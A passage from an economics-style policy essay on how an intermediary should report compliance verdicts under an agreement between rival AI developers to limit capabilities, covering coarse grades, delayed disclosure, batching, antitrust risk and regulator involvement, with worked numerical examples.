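Some real cartels have deliberately hidden information from their own members. *Information exchange in cartels* describes one that first exchanged each firm's sales figures and later shared only totals. In the lysine cartel, the Swiss consulting firm AC-Treuhand audited the members' sales, much as an intermediary would audit A and B. But totals don't hide much in a small group. Japan's competition authority refused to let two producers of titanium sponge exchange even totals, because each could subtract its own sales and find the other's.

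Sugaya and Wolitzky (2018) explain in *Maintaining Privacy in Cartels* that a cartel can sometimes sustain higher profits when each firm's actions and results are hidden from the others, because information about rivals shows a firm how to cheat more profitably. Their earlier draft (2017) identifies one type of cartel for which privacy can be best, in which each firm acts as a monopolist in its home market and stays out of the others' markets.

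*The Value of Privacy in Cartels*, by Kawai, Nakabayashi and Ortner, studies a detected bidding ring whose members took turns winning contracts. When the ring feared defection, it kept the winning bid secret from the members who had agreed to lose. Suppose, with invented figures, that the chosen winner bids either $100 million or $90 million, with equal probability, and that a defector could do the work for $80 million. A defector who knows the bid can go just below it and earn almost $15 million on average. A defector who doesn't know it can bid just below $100 million and win half the time, or bid just below $90 million and always win. Either way, it expects to earn only about $10 million.

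AI developers could face the same problem. Suppose A's temptation to break the limit is 7 in months when B has nothing ready to launch and 3 in months when B has something ready, and both kinds of month are equally likely. The intermediary catches every violation but has a 5% false-alarm rate, so with δ = 0.9 the agreement deters temptations up to 5.90. If A knows nothing about B's schedule, it expects to gain 5 by cheating, so it complies. If A can tell from detailed monthly reports on B which kind of month it is, it will wait for a month when the temptation is 7 and then cheat.

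Kandori's result is consistent with this one because the two concern different kinds of information. Kandori's signal reveals what a player did last month. In a pure-strategy equilibrium, the players can already work out what the others will do next, so the signal doesn't help them plan a better deviation. In the bidding ring, the members who had agreed to lose did not know the winner's bid, and information about it would have helped them cheat. A and B are in a similar position regarding each other's launch plans.

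Telling B how A kept or broke its promise can therefore support cooperation, but revealing A's strength and schedule can undermine it. A log-perplexity score reveals both kinds of information. Grading only the fails separates them fairly well, because B learns how serious a violation was but can't tell a strong compliant developer from a weak one.

An intermediary could also choose what to disclose based on how tempting the information is. *Collusion with Optimal Information Disclosure* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2026) studies competing firms whose intermediary, such as a pricing algorithm, observes demand or costs and reveals only what will maximise their joint profit. The best policy is "upper censorship", in which the intermediary reveals the state of the market up to a certain level and hides everything above it. The firms then set the same price across all the hidden states. In our example,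 the intermediary would not tell A which months bring a temptation of 7. Consumers usually want such arrangements to fail, but the public may benefit if A and B restrain each other.

Economists can't yet say in every case whether information makes collusion easier or harder, and Wolitzky has said he would like a much more thorough account (MIT News, 2018). The same article reports that in his model with Sugaya, transparency is associated with collusion particularly when business conditions are volatile. Rapid and unpredictable AI progress might therefore be a reason to share more, though it could also create more moments when cheating is unusually profitable.

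### Who applies for a certificate?

Certifiers often measure quality precisely but publish only a coarse grade. In an example from *Coarse Grades* (Harbaugh and Rasmusen, 2018), a certifier announces "Pass" when it could have announced 73 out of 100. The paper shows that the public can learn more from the coarse grade, because more candidates of middling quality apply for certification.

In an invented example, quality is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, the public values each developer at its expected quality, and applying reduces a developer's payoff by the equivalent of 40 points.

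1. If the certifier publishes exact scores, only developers above 80 apply. The public thinks that everyone else averages 40, so a developer at 70 would end up with 70 − 40 = 30 by applying, and does better by staying away.
2. If the certifier publishes only a pass at 50 or above, everyone who can pass applies. Those who pass average 75, which leaves 35 after the cost, while those who stay away average 25.

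Exact scores reveal the quality of a fifth of developers precisely but reveal very little about the others. The public's best guess at a developer's quality is wrong by 16 points on average with exact scores, compared with 12.5 with a pass or fail. If applying were free, almost every developer would seek an exact score, through the unravelling described earlier, and the public would learn more from the scores.

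For A, the main drawback of joining an agreement may be the information that leaks. If so, exact scores would deter A for two reasons: they leak more, and they don't let A share a grade with stronger performers. A coarse report therefore helps when developers are deciding whether to join. Once A has joined and every report is compulsory, the report's format no longer affects participation, and a finer report always reveals more.

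### Banks that insure one another

Bank regulators face a similar choice when they run stress tests, which estimate whether each bank could survive a crisis. Goldstein and Leitner (2018), in *Stress tests and information disclosure*, point out that publishing the results can destroy opportunities for banks to share risk, because banks can insure one another only while they don't know which of them will need the money. Economists call this the Hirshleifer effect.

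Suppose four banks each need $100 million to survive. They will have $120 million, $110 million, $90 million and $80 million, but none of them knows which amount it will have. If they agree to share equally, all four will survive. If the regulator publishes every result before they agree, the two strong banks will refuse to share and the two weak ones will fail.

Now suppose the weakest bank will have only $60 million. The total is too small to save all four, and if each bank keeps its own money, two survive. If the regulator announces only which bank is weakest, the other three share $320 million and all survive. This fits an earlier version of Goldstein and Leitner's paper, which found that no disclosure is best in normal times and partial disclosure in bad times. In the published version, the best policy may be full disclosure, no disclosure or a single cutoff, but under some conditions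 it needs several cutoffs or puts some stronger and weaker banks in the same group.

An agreement between A and B can also work as insurance. Before either knows who will first reach a dangerous capability, both might promise that the leader will pause and share its safety tools. If the intermediary published exact scores before they signed, the likely leader would see that it would be the one to pause and share, and might refuse to sign. A report of only a pass at 0.70 leaves more doubt about who is ahead. But hiding everything, as with the banks in normal times, would not work for A and B, because they choose their own conduct and without any report neither could deter the other from cheating.

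### What outsiders read from OpenAI's curve

OpenAI's perplexity figures show what rivals can learn from published scores, although the company released them itself rather than through an intermediary. Under a limit of 0.70, the verdict on every released model would presumably have been a pass.

The curve covers 13 models measured on one fixed dataset. Mowshowitz attributes OpenAI's progress during the flat stretch from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2 almost entirely to post-training and reasoning, apart from the larger GPT-4.5. GPT-5.5, released much later, scored about the same as GPT-4.5.

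The faster fall in loss in 2026 drew the most attention. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, METR, 2026) fitted two straight lines to the data. OpenAI's log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. At the new rate, a developer with a model at 0.76 would reach 0.70 in less than five months, compared with 2.7 years at the old rate. A rival could use such a forecast to plan its own training, and the parties to an agreement could use it to estimate how soon a limit would restrain anyone.

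How far to trust the forecast depends on why the curve steepened. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong user argues that public information explains most of the jump. OpenAI had reportedly failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and its president described a model from around March 2026, code-named Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. The company could then apply those advances with computing power it had built up in the meantime. If so, the steep stretch partly reflects delayed progress arriving all at once, and a rival who extended the line would overestimate OpenAI. The user offers this as a baseline that other explanations should improve on and doesn't claim to know it is true.

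OpenAI gives a similar explanation. According to The Free Press Journal, a footnote to the post attributes the acceleration mainly to long-term investment in research and computing, and only partly to automation, though AI had already contributed meaningfully to the design of the latest models.

The flat stretch may also be misleading. Mowshowitz relays a concern that the chart may not correct for a change of tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Log-perplexity is an average per token, so it depends on how many tokens there are. Suppose a model's total for a passage is 91. If the tokenizer cuts the passage into 100 tokens, the model scores 0.91, but with 90 larger tokens the same total gives 1.01. A model that predicts the passage equally well would therefore look worse, and a real improvement could show up as a flat stretch.

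METR left the chart's unreleased internal model out of its fit, but readers have tried to work out which models produced OpenAI's recent results. The same LessWrong user guessed from the chart's labels that OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, came from GPT-6.2 Astra or an internal model built on the same pretraining run. The user estimated from this that five or six months separated Spud from GPT-6.2.

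Scores can give clues to a model's identity even when its name is removed. A chart in METR's report on Anthropic showed several anonymous models' scores on a measure of general capability. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a reader noticed that two of them had the same dates as public models and guessed they were other versions from the same pretraining runs. The scores in each pair differed by 1.6 to 1.7 points, or about three weeks of progress at the trend of 29 points a year. The reader also guessed that another model belonged to Anthropic's Mythos family because of its timing and high score. These guesses are unconfirmed, but a competitor with better sources could test them.

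Microsoft is one of two other developers that have since published their own figures. HeadTopics reported that its base model scored 0.819 on OpenAI's dataset. Exame's *Microsoft usa 16 mil chips da Nvidia para treinar sua nova aposta* (2026) had already described what appears to be the same model in October. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, of which 80 billion are active at a time, and Microsoft trained it on 16,000 Nvidia GB200 chips for 38 days. A rival who combines the two reports can estimate that about 14.6 million chip-hours were enough to reach 0.819, which neither report reveals alone.

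Anthropic answered on 4 December, twelve days after OpenAI's post. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published the company's pretraining loss over time and said he was eager to collaborate on shared measures. He calls loss an excellent research tool, partly because it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but says a complete system of limits would have to make up for its drawbacks. Four days earlier, Mowshowitz had called on Anthropic and Google to publish their scores. He argued that the scores need not be comparable between companies at first, because how each company's own models change over time matters most. A rival can also use a developer's curve to tell that its progress has sped up, even if the rival can't tell which of them is ahead.

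## What does delay protect, and how long can it be?

If the intermediary holds back a June verdict until September, B still learns as much about where A stood in June as it would have learned at the time, which is 0.918 bits on average under B's original beliefs. The delay makes that information less useful, because A may have a different model by September.

In the earlier launch example, where B stood to earn $300 million or lose $900 million, an immediate verdict was worth $200 million to B. Now suppose that after a pass, A has a 10% chance each month of crossing the limit. If c is the chance that A has crossed it since the check, launching after a pass earns B an average of 300 − 1,200c million dollars. B expects a pass two times in three, so an older verdict is worth less:

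| Age of the verdict | Chance that A has crossed the limit since a pass | Value of the verdict to B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | $200 million |
| 1 month | 10% | $120 million |
| 2 months | 19% | $48 million |
| 3 months | 27% | Nothing |

After three months, B would wait whatever the verdict was. The old verdict still gives B 0.44 bits about whether A has a model below 0.70 today, but that is too little to change B's decision. If A moved more slowly, with only a 2% chance of crossing the limit each month, a three-month-old verdict would still be worth $153 million.

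### How fast does the information age?

The research organisation Epoch AI has measured how long AI models stay ahead of their competitors by recording each time a new model takes first place on its Capabilities Index. GPT-4 led for 352 days. From February 2024 to June 2026, 17 other models took the lead, holding it for a median of about seven weeks. If A only wants to hide that it has the best model on the market, a two-month delay would usually be enough.

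A company can stay ahead for longer than any one of its models. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days in 2024, then lost the top place to OpenAI's o1, which led for another 98. Epoch AI also counts any increase in the score as a change of leader, even if the difference is within the margin of error. It says several leads would be moderately longer if it counted only statistically significant changes.

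The time competitors take to match a capability gives another estimate of how quickly the information ages. Epoch AI found that between January and May 2026, the best open-weight models were an average of four months behind the best closed ones. This counts an open model as caught up once the closed model is no longer significantly better. If the open model must score higher, the gap is six months. Both figures may be too low, because open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks and developers of closed models don't always release their best ones. Epoch AI also found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months.

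These figures suggest that a developer's rank can become outdated in about two months, while news that it has reached a certain level may matter for four to seven months. But the index mostly tracks released models, and a verdict may cover a model that A has not released. If A uses a model internally for three months before launching it, delaying the verdict by two months would still give B a month's notice of the launch.

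The intermediary could instead wait until A releases the model, when B can test it anyway. This would protect A's launch plans very well, but B might never hear about a forbidden model that A kept for its own research.

### Methods and plans

Some information remains useful long after a model has lost its lead. If B learns from a verdict that A broke a promise not to use a particular training technique, B can still try that technique a year later. The information loses its value only when researchers find a better technique or B discovers the same one independently.

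Information about long-term plans also goes out of date slowly, because a large data centre takes a long time to build and then serves several generations of models. If A fails a check on a promise not to expand its computing capacity, B learns something about the models A will be able to train in later years, and delaying the verdict by six months hides little of this.

B can also use old verdicts to estimate where A stands now. Suppose B learns in December that A was at 0.72 in June, and believes that this figure falls by between 0.01 and 0.03 each quarter as A improves. B can then place A between 0.66 and 0.70 in December. Delay therefore protects A's current position best when A's progress is hard to predict.

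### What does waiting cost?

In the simple monthly game, A received 1 for a month of restraint and 1 + g for a month of cheating, and the first fail ended cooperation. Now suppose the intermediary detects every violation and never raises a false alarm, but reports each month's verdict d months late.

1. If A always complies, it gets 1 a month forever, which is worth 1/(1 − δ).
2. If A starts cheating, B doesn't find out until d months after the end of the first month. A can therefore cheat for d + 1 months, which is worth (1 + g)(1 − δ^(d+1))/(1 − δ). After that, it gets nothing.
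3. A therefore does at least as well by complying if

g ≤ δ^(d+1) / (1 − δ^(d+1)).

With δ = 0.9, even a short delay greatly weakens deterrence:

| Delay | Largest temptation deterred if A can keep cheating until B finds out | Largest temptation deterred if A can cheat for only one month |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 9 |
| 1 month | 4.26 | 8.10 |
| 3 months | 1.91 | 6.56 |
| 6 months | 0.92 | 4.78 |
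| 12 months | 0.34 | 2.54 |

Delaying the verdict makes it matter whether A plans to cheat once or every month. After cheating in the first month, A has no reason to stop, because the agreement will end anyway when B sees the verdict. A developer that has trained a forbidden model can also keep profiting from it, so the middle column is usually the relevant one.

*Delayed-Response Strategies in Repeated Games with Observation Lags* (Fudenberg, Ishii and Kominers, 2011) provides another way to derive the same limit. With a three-month delay, A and B can divide the months into four separate games. The first includes January, May and September, the second includes February, June and October, and so on. The verdict on January arrives at the end of April, in time for B to respond in May. Each game then works as if there were no delay, except that the next turn is four months away. A's discount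 factor between turns is 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.656, and 0.656/(1 − 0.656) is again 1.91.

Fudenberg and colleagues use this construction to prove that sufficiently patient players can still reach any outcome they could reach with immediate information, as long as the delay never exceeds a fixed limit. They may need to be more patient, however. A's δ would have to rise from 0.9 to 0.974 to deter a temptation of 9 despite a three-month delay.

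We can also rearrange the condition to find the longest delay that still deters a given temptation:

d ≤ ln(g/(1 + g)) / ln δ − 1.

With δ = 0.9, the parties can wait up to nine whole months if A's temptation is 0.5, five if it is 1, and one if it is 3. If it is 5, they can't wait even a month.

These limits assume that B can still punish A after the delay. If A can gain a decisive lead in that time, B's punishment would come too late. In the main example of *Agreements Have a Clock*, a six-month delay would let a secret programme launched late in the pause catch up before the leader heard of it.

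### Can waiting prevent mistakes?

Delay weakens the agreement in the ways described so far, but it can also help when monitoring is imperfect. Pearce, Abreu and Milgrom (1991) note in *Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships* that reporting sooner is equivalent to making the players more patient when monitoring is perfect. This equivalence fails under imperfect monitoring, because waiting lets the players combine several uncertain results before they decide whether to punish anyone.

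*Reputation and Information Lag* (Obara and Bhaskar, 2019) models players who see the results of the last n periods together, once every n periods. In this model, the players' payoff rises with n. If they are also very patient, it approaches what they would earn if they always cooperated and never punished anyone by mistake.

A and B could use three-month batches. The intermediary would still check A every month, with an 80% detection rate and a 5% false-alarm rate, but would report only once a quarter. It would have to decide how many bad monthly results count as a fail. With δ = 0.9 and a permanent breakdown after the first fail, the rules compare as follows:

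| Rule | Temptation deterred for one month of cheating | Temptation deterred for a whole quarter of cheating | Chance that a compliant A fails in a quarter | Value of the agreement to a compliant A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report every month | 4.66 | 4.66 | 14.3% | 6.90 |
| Quarterly fail after at least one bad month | 3.57 | 1.65 | 14.3% | 7.23 |
| Quarterly fail after at least two bad months | 0.51 | 2.35 | 0.7% | 9.81 |
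| Quarterly fail after three bad months | 0.01 | 1.38 | 0.01% | 10.00 |

If a fail requires two bad months, the intermediary reports a fail 89.6% of the time when A cheats all quarter, but just 7.9% of the time when A cheats only in the first month. In the second case, a fail requires a false alarm in at least one of the other two months, or in both if the intermediary misses the violation. A can therefore cheat for one month at a time with little risk of a fail.

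If A's temptation is 0.5, the two-month rule deters both kinds of cheating, and the agreement lasts more than 34 years on average if A complies. The agreement is worth 9.81 to A, compared with 9.67 under monthly reporting, even if A and B soften the monthly punishment with the random draw described earlier. If A's temptation is 1, the two-month rule fails. A and B would also have to end the agreement after some quarters with only one bad month, and most of the advantage over monthly reporting would disappear.

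The two-month rule also works only if A doesn't see the monthly results. If A knew it had passed the first two months, it could cheat in the third without risk, because one bad month can't cause a fail. If it knew it had already failed two months, it would have no reason to comply in the third, because the verdict would be a fail either way.

Issuing one pass or fail per quarter instead of one per month also reduces the leak, from at most twelve bits a year to at most four. Delay alone doesn't reduce it. If the intermediary held the three monthly verdicts and published them all at the end of the quarter, B would eventually learn as much as before.

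Obara and Bhaskar show how much a lag can save in a related model. A firm sells to a series of customers who can't see how much effort it puts into quality, and the quality of each product becomes public only after a lag. With g for the firm's temptation to save effort, and p and q for the chances of poor quality under high and low effort, the firm's best equilibrium payoff is

1 − (1/(1 + E)) · g/(q/p − 1),

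where E is the expected discounted waiting time before any new signal arrives. Without a lag, E is zero. If g is 1 and the error rates are again 80% and 5%, the firm loses 6.7% of the value of cooperation. With a one-month lag, a very patient firm loses only 3.3%, because the threat of one punishment deters it in more than one month.

An unpredictable lag helps less than a fixed one. If each result arrives either immediately or after two months, with equal probability, the average lag is still one month but the loss is 3.8%. A and B should therefore prefer fixed reporting dates if they want to reduce mistaken punishment as well as hide A's schedule.

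The formula holds only when the firm is patient enough, and each customer deals with the firm just once. B has a continuing relationship with A and plans of its own, so the percentages don't apply directly to an AI agreement.

### Two years before the names come out

The US Federal Reserve has long experience of delaying the release of sensitive information about the short-term loans it makes to banks through its discount window. Banks worry that others will take such borrowing as a sign of weakness. The loans were confidential until the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Reserve's Discount Window*. For loans made since 21 July 2010, the Federal Reserve has had to publish each borrower's name, the amount and the interest rate about two years later (Federal Reserve, 2010).

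The delay can depend on the type of loan. For special emergency lending facilities, the law requires disclosure one year after the facility's authorisation ends (Federal Reserve, 2020).

Different audiences also learn different things at different times. In March 2023, after Silicon Valley Bank failed, the Federal Reserve started an emergency lending programme for banks. Bloomberg's *Fed to Publish New Emergency Loan Totals This Week Without Naming Names* (2023) reported that the Federal Reserve would publish total borrowing weekly but withhold the borrowers' names from the public for two years. The weekly total was rather like a pooled verdict, since readers could see how much help banks needed but not which banks had asked for it. The Federal Reserve also collects a report from borrowers, which it keeps confidential unless it has already disclosed the borrower's identity under the two-year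 rule.

A two-year delay seems long enough to prevent a bank run, which can happen within days. Yet the Congressional Research Service reports that three-quarters of surveyed banks said the disclosures discouraged them from borrowing. The survey suggests that delay may not reassure institutions that fear for their reputation, though it doesn't prove that a bank would otherwise have borrowed. An AI developer might likewise refuse to join an agreement because any failing verdict would eventually be published with its name.

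A and B could not simply copy the two-year delay. The Federal Reserve decides whether to lend and doesn't need other banks to punish a borrower. If A complied only because of how B would react, the largest temptation the agreement could deter would fall from 9 to 0.08 with a two-year delay.

### Old data and antitrust law

US competition authorities once treated old data as less dangerous to share. Under their 1996 policy statements on health care, competitors could normally exchange price and cost data through a third party if the data were more than three months old, came from at least five contributors, and no contributor accounted for more than 25%. The third party also had to combine the data so that readers couldn't identify any one contributor. According to the law firm Winston & Strawn, this "safety zone" was especially influential in the design of data exchanges, and companies far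 outside health care relied on it.

The authorities worried that rivals would use shared data to stop competing, whereas A worries that B will use a verdict to compete harder. Delay can help with both problems. A cartel that sees only old, combined figures has trouble catching a member that cheats. The same rule would make it harder for A and B to enforce a safety promise, because news of a violation would come late and a combined report would not show who had cheated. Two developers couldn't meet the five-contributor rule in any case.

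The safety zone no longer exists. The Justice Department withdrew its statements in February 2023, and the Federal Trade Commission did the same on 14 July. Faegre Drinker's *FTC Joins DOJ and Withdraws Policy Statements Governing Information Exchanges* (2023) says the commission would now judge exchanges case by case under general antitrust principles. K&L Gates' *FTC Joins DOJ in Withdrawing from Long-Standing Health Care Antitrust Policy Statements* points out that the old statements never bound the agencies, though they served as important guidance.

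Withdrawing the statements did not make every exchange illegal. Loughlin, Bernick and colleagues explain that the courts decide what is legal, although a judge may consider the withdrawal. They conclude that companies in all industries now face more risk and uncertainty. A and B can still reveal less competitive detail in their reports by using a third party, waiting, and publishing only a pass or fail, but they can no longer rely on a three-month rule.

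The agreement to slow AI development may be a bigger legal problem than the verdict on whether a developer complied with it. Holland & Knight, a law firm that analyzed Amodei's September proposal, warns that a court could treat such an agreement as one between competitors to restrict output. If that is the agreement's only purpose, the court would find it illegal without weighing its benefits, and a safety justification would probably not change the outcome. If the restriction is part of a legitimate collaboration, the court would weigh its benefits to competition against its harms.

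Delaying a verdict can't make an unlawful limit lawful. A plaintiff might even use the verdicts as evidence that A and B were policing such a limit.

Some verdicts carry less risk than others. Holland & Knight notes that companies can accept embedded evaluators without coordinating with competitors. If A and B each decided independently to keep a monitor running and to let an evaluator publish whether they had done so, they would face less risk than if they agreed on a limit of 0.70. The firm also contrasts a promise to "collectively slow capability development" with joint investment in safety research by companies that set their own timelines.

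A and B would probably want the government's help before agreeing to a shared limit. Existing laws that protect joint research offer only partial protection, and Amodei mentioned government mediation or antitrust waivers. If lawmakers create a new exemption, they will have to decide how quickly rivals may see one another's verdicts. Copying the 1996 conditions would protect trade secrets but leave rivals little ability to enforce the agreement themselves.

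### Telling the intermediary first

The parties can avoid much of the harm from delay if someone other than B can act immediately. The intermediary or a regulator would learn of a violation as soon as the check was complete, while B would receive the verdict months later. Prompt consequences would deter A even if they didn't come from B.

Suppose the intermediary can stop a violation after one month and prevent A from resuming it. A then gains from only one month of cheating but still loses B's cooperation when the verdict arrives. The largest temptation the agreement can deter rises from 1.91 to 6.56 with a three-month delay, and from 0.34 to 2.54 with a twelve-month delay, again assuming perfect detection and δ = 0.9.

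A regulator could also immediately impose the kind of fine described earlier, without telling B. This works only if A can't refuse to pay. A regulator can enforce the fine through the courts, but an intermediary hired by A may only be able to threaten to tell B.

That threat can leave the delay protecting almost nothing. Suppose the agreement delays ordinary verdicts by six months but requires the intermediary to warn B within a month if A refuses to correct a violation. If B hears nothing for a month, it can infer that A either complied or corrected the violation. If correcting it means deleting the forbidden model, B then knows that A has no model below 0.70 from the period checked, which is as much as B would learn from a pass verdict delivered without delay.

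To preserve the delay, the urgent warning would have to go to a regulator instead, and the regulator would have to act in secret. It could privately order A to stop a training run, but a public fine or the sudden cancellation of a launch would alert B.

Amodei's proposals could provide the first stage of such a system. Holland & Knight says embedded evaluators report incidents in real time, and Amodei wrote in November that these evaluators had begun work at Anthropic. He wants legislation to require them, along with testing, audits and limits on the speed of development. If the law also let a regulator order a remedy, the regulator could act on an evaluator's warning long before competitors saw a verdict.

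B would have to trust that regulator in the meantime. A regulator might act slowly, accept a poor excuse or want a domestic developer to stay ahead of foreign rivals. The delayed verdict would let B check how the regulator had behaved. If B learned that A had been in breach for five months and the regulator had done nothing, B could leave the agreement or demand a different regulator. The delay would still have to be short enough for B to recover if the regulator failed.

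Early action can also interfere with batching. If the intermediary told A about every bad monthly result, A could work out when cheating was safe under the two-month rule. The intermediary could instead investigate the first bad result without telling A, and order a remedy only once it had strong evidence.

When an agreement has several rivals, they should all receive the delayed verdict on the same day. If B heard in March and another developer in April, B could adjust its launch a month earlier. The verdict might also arrive at different times by accident. Fudenberg and colleagues consider players who receive information after random delays and don't know when the others have received it. In their solution, everyone waits to respond until the information has very probably reached all the players. A fixed response date would serve the same purpose for AI developers, although each extra month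 of waiting would give a violator another month to profit.
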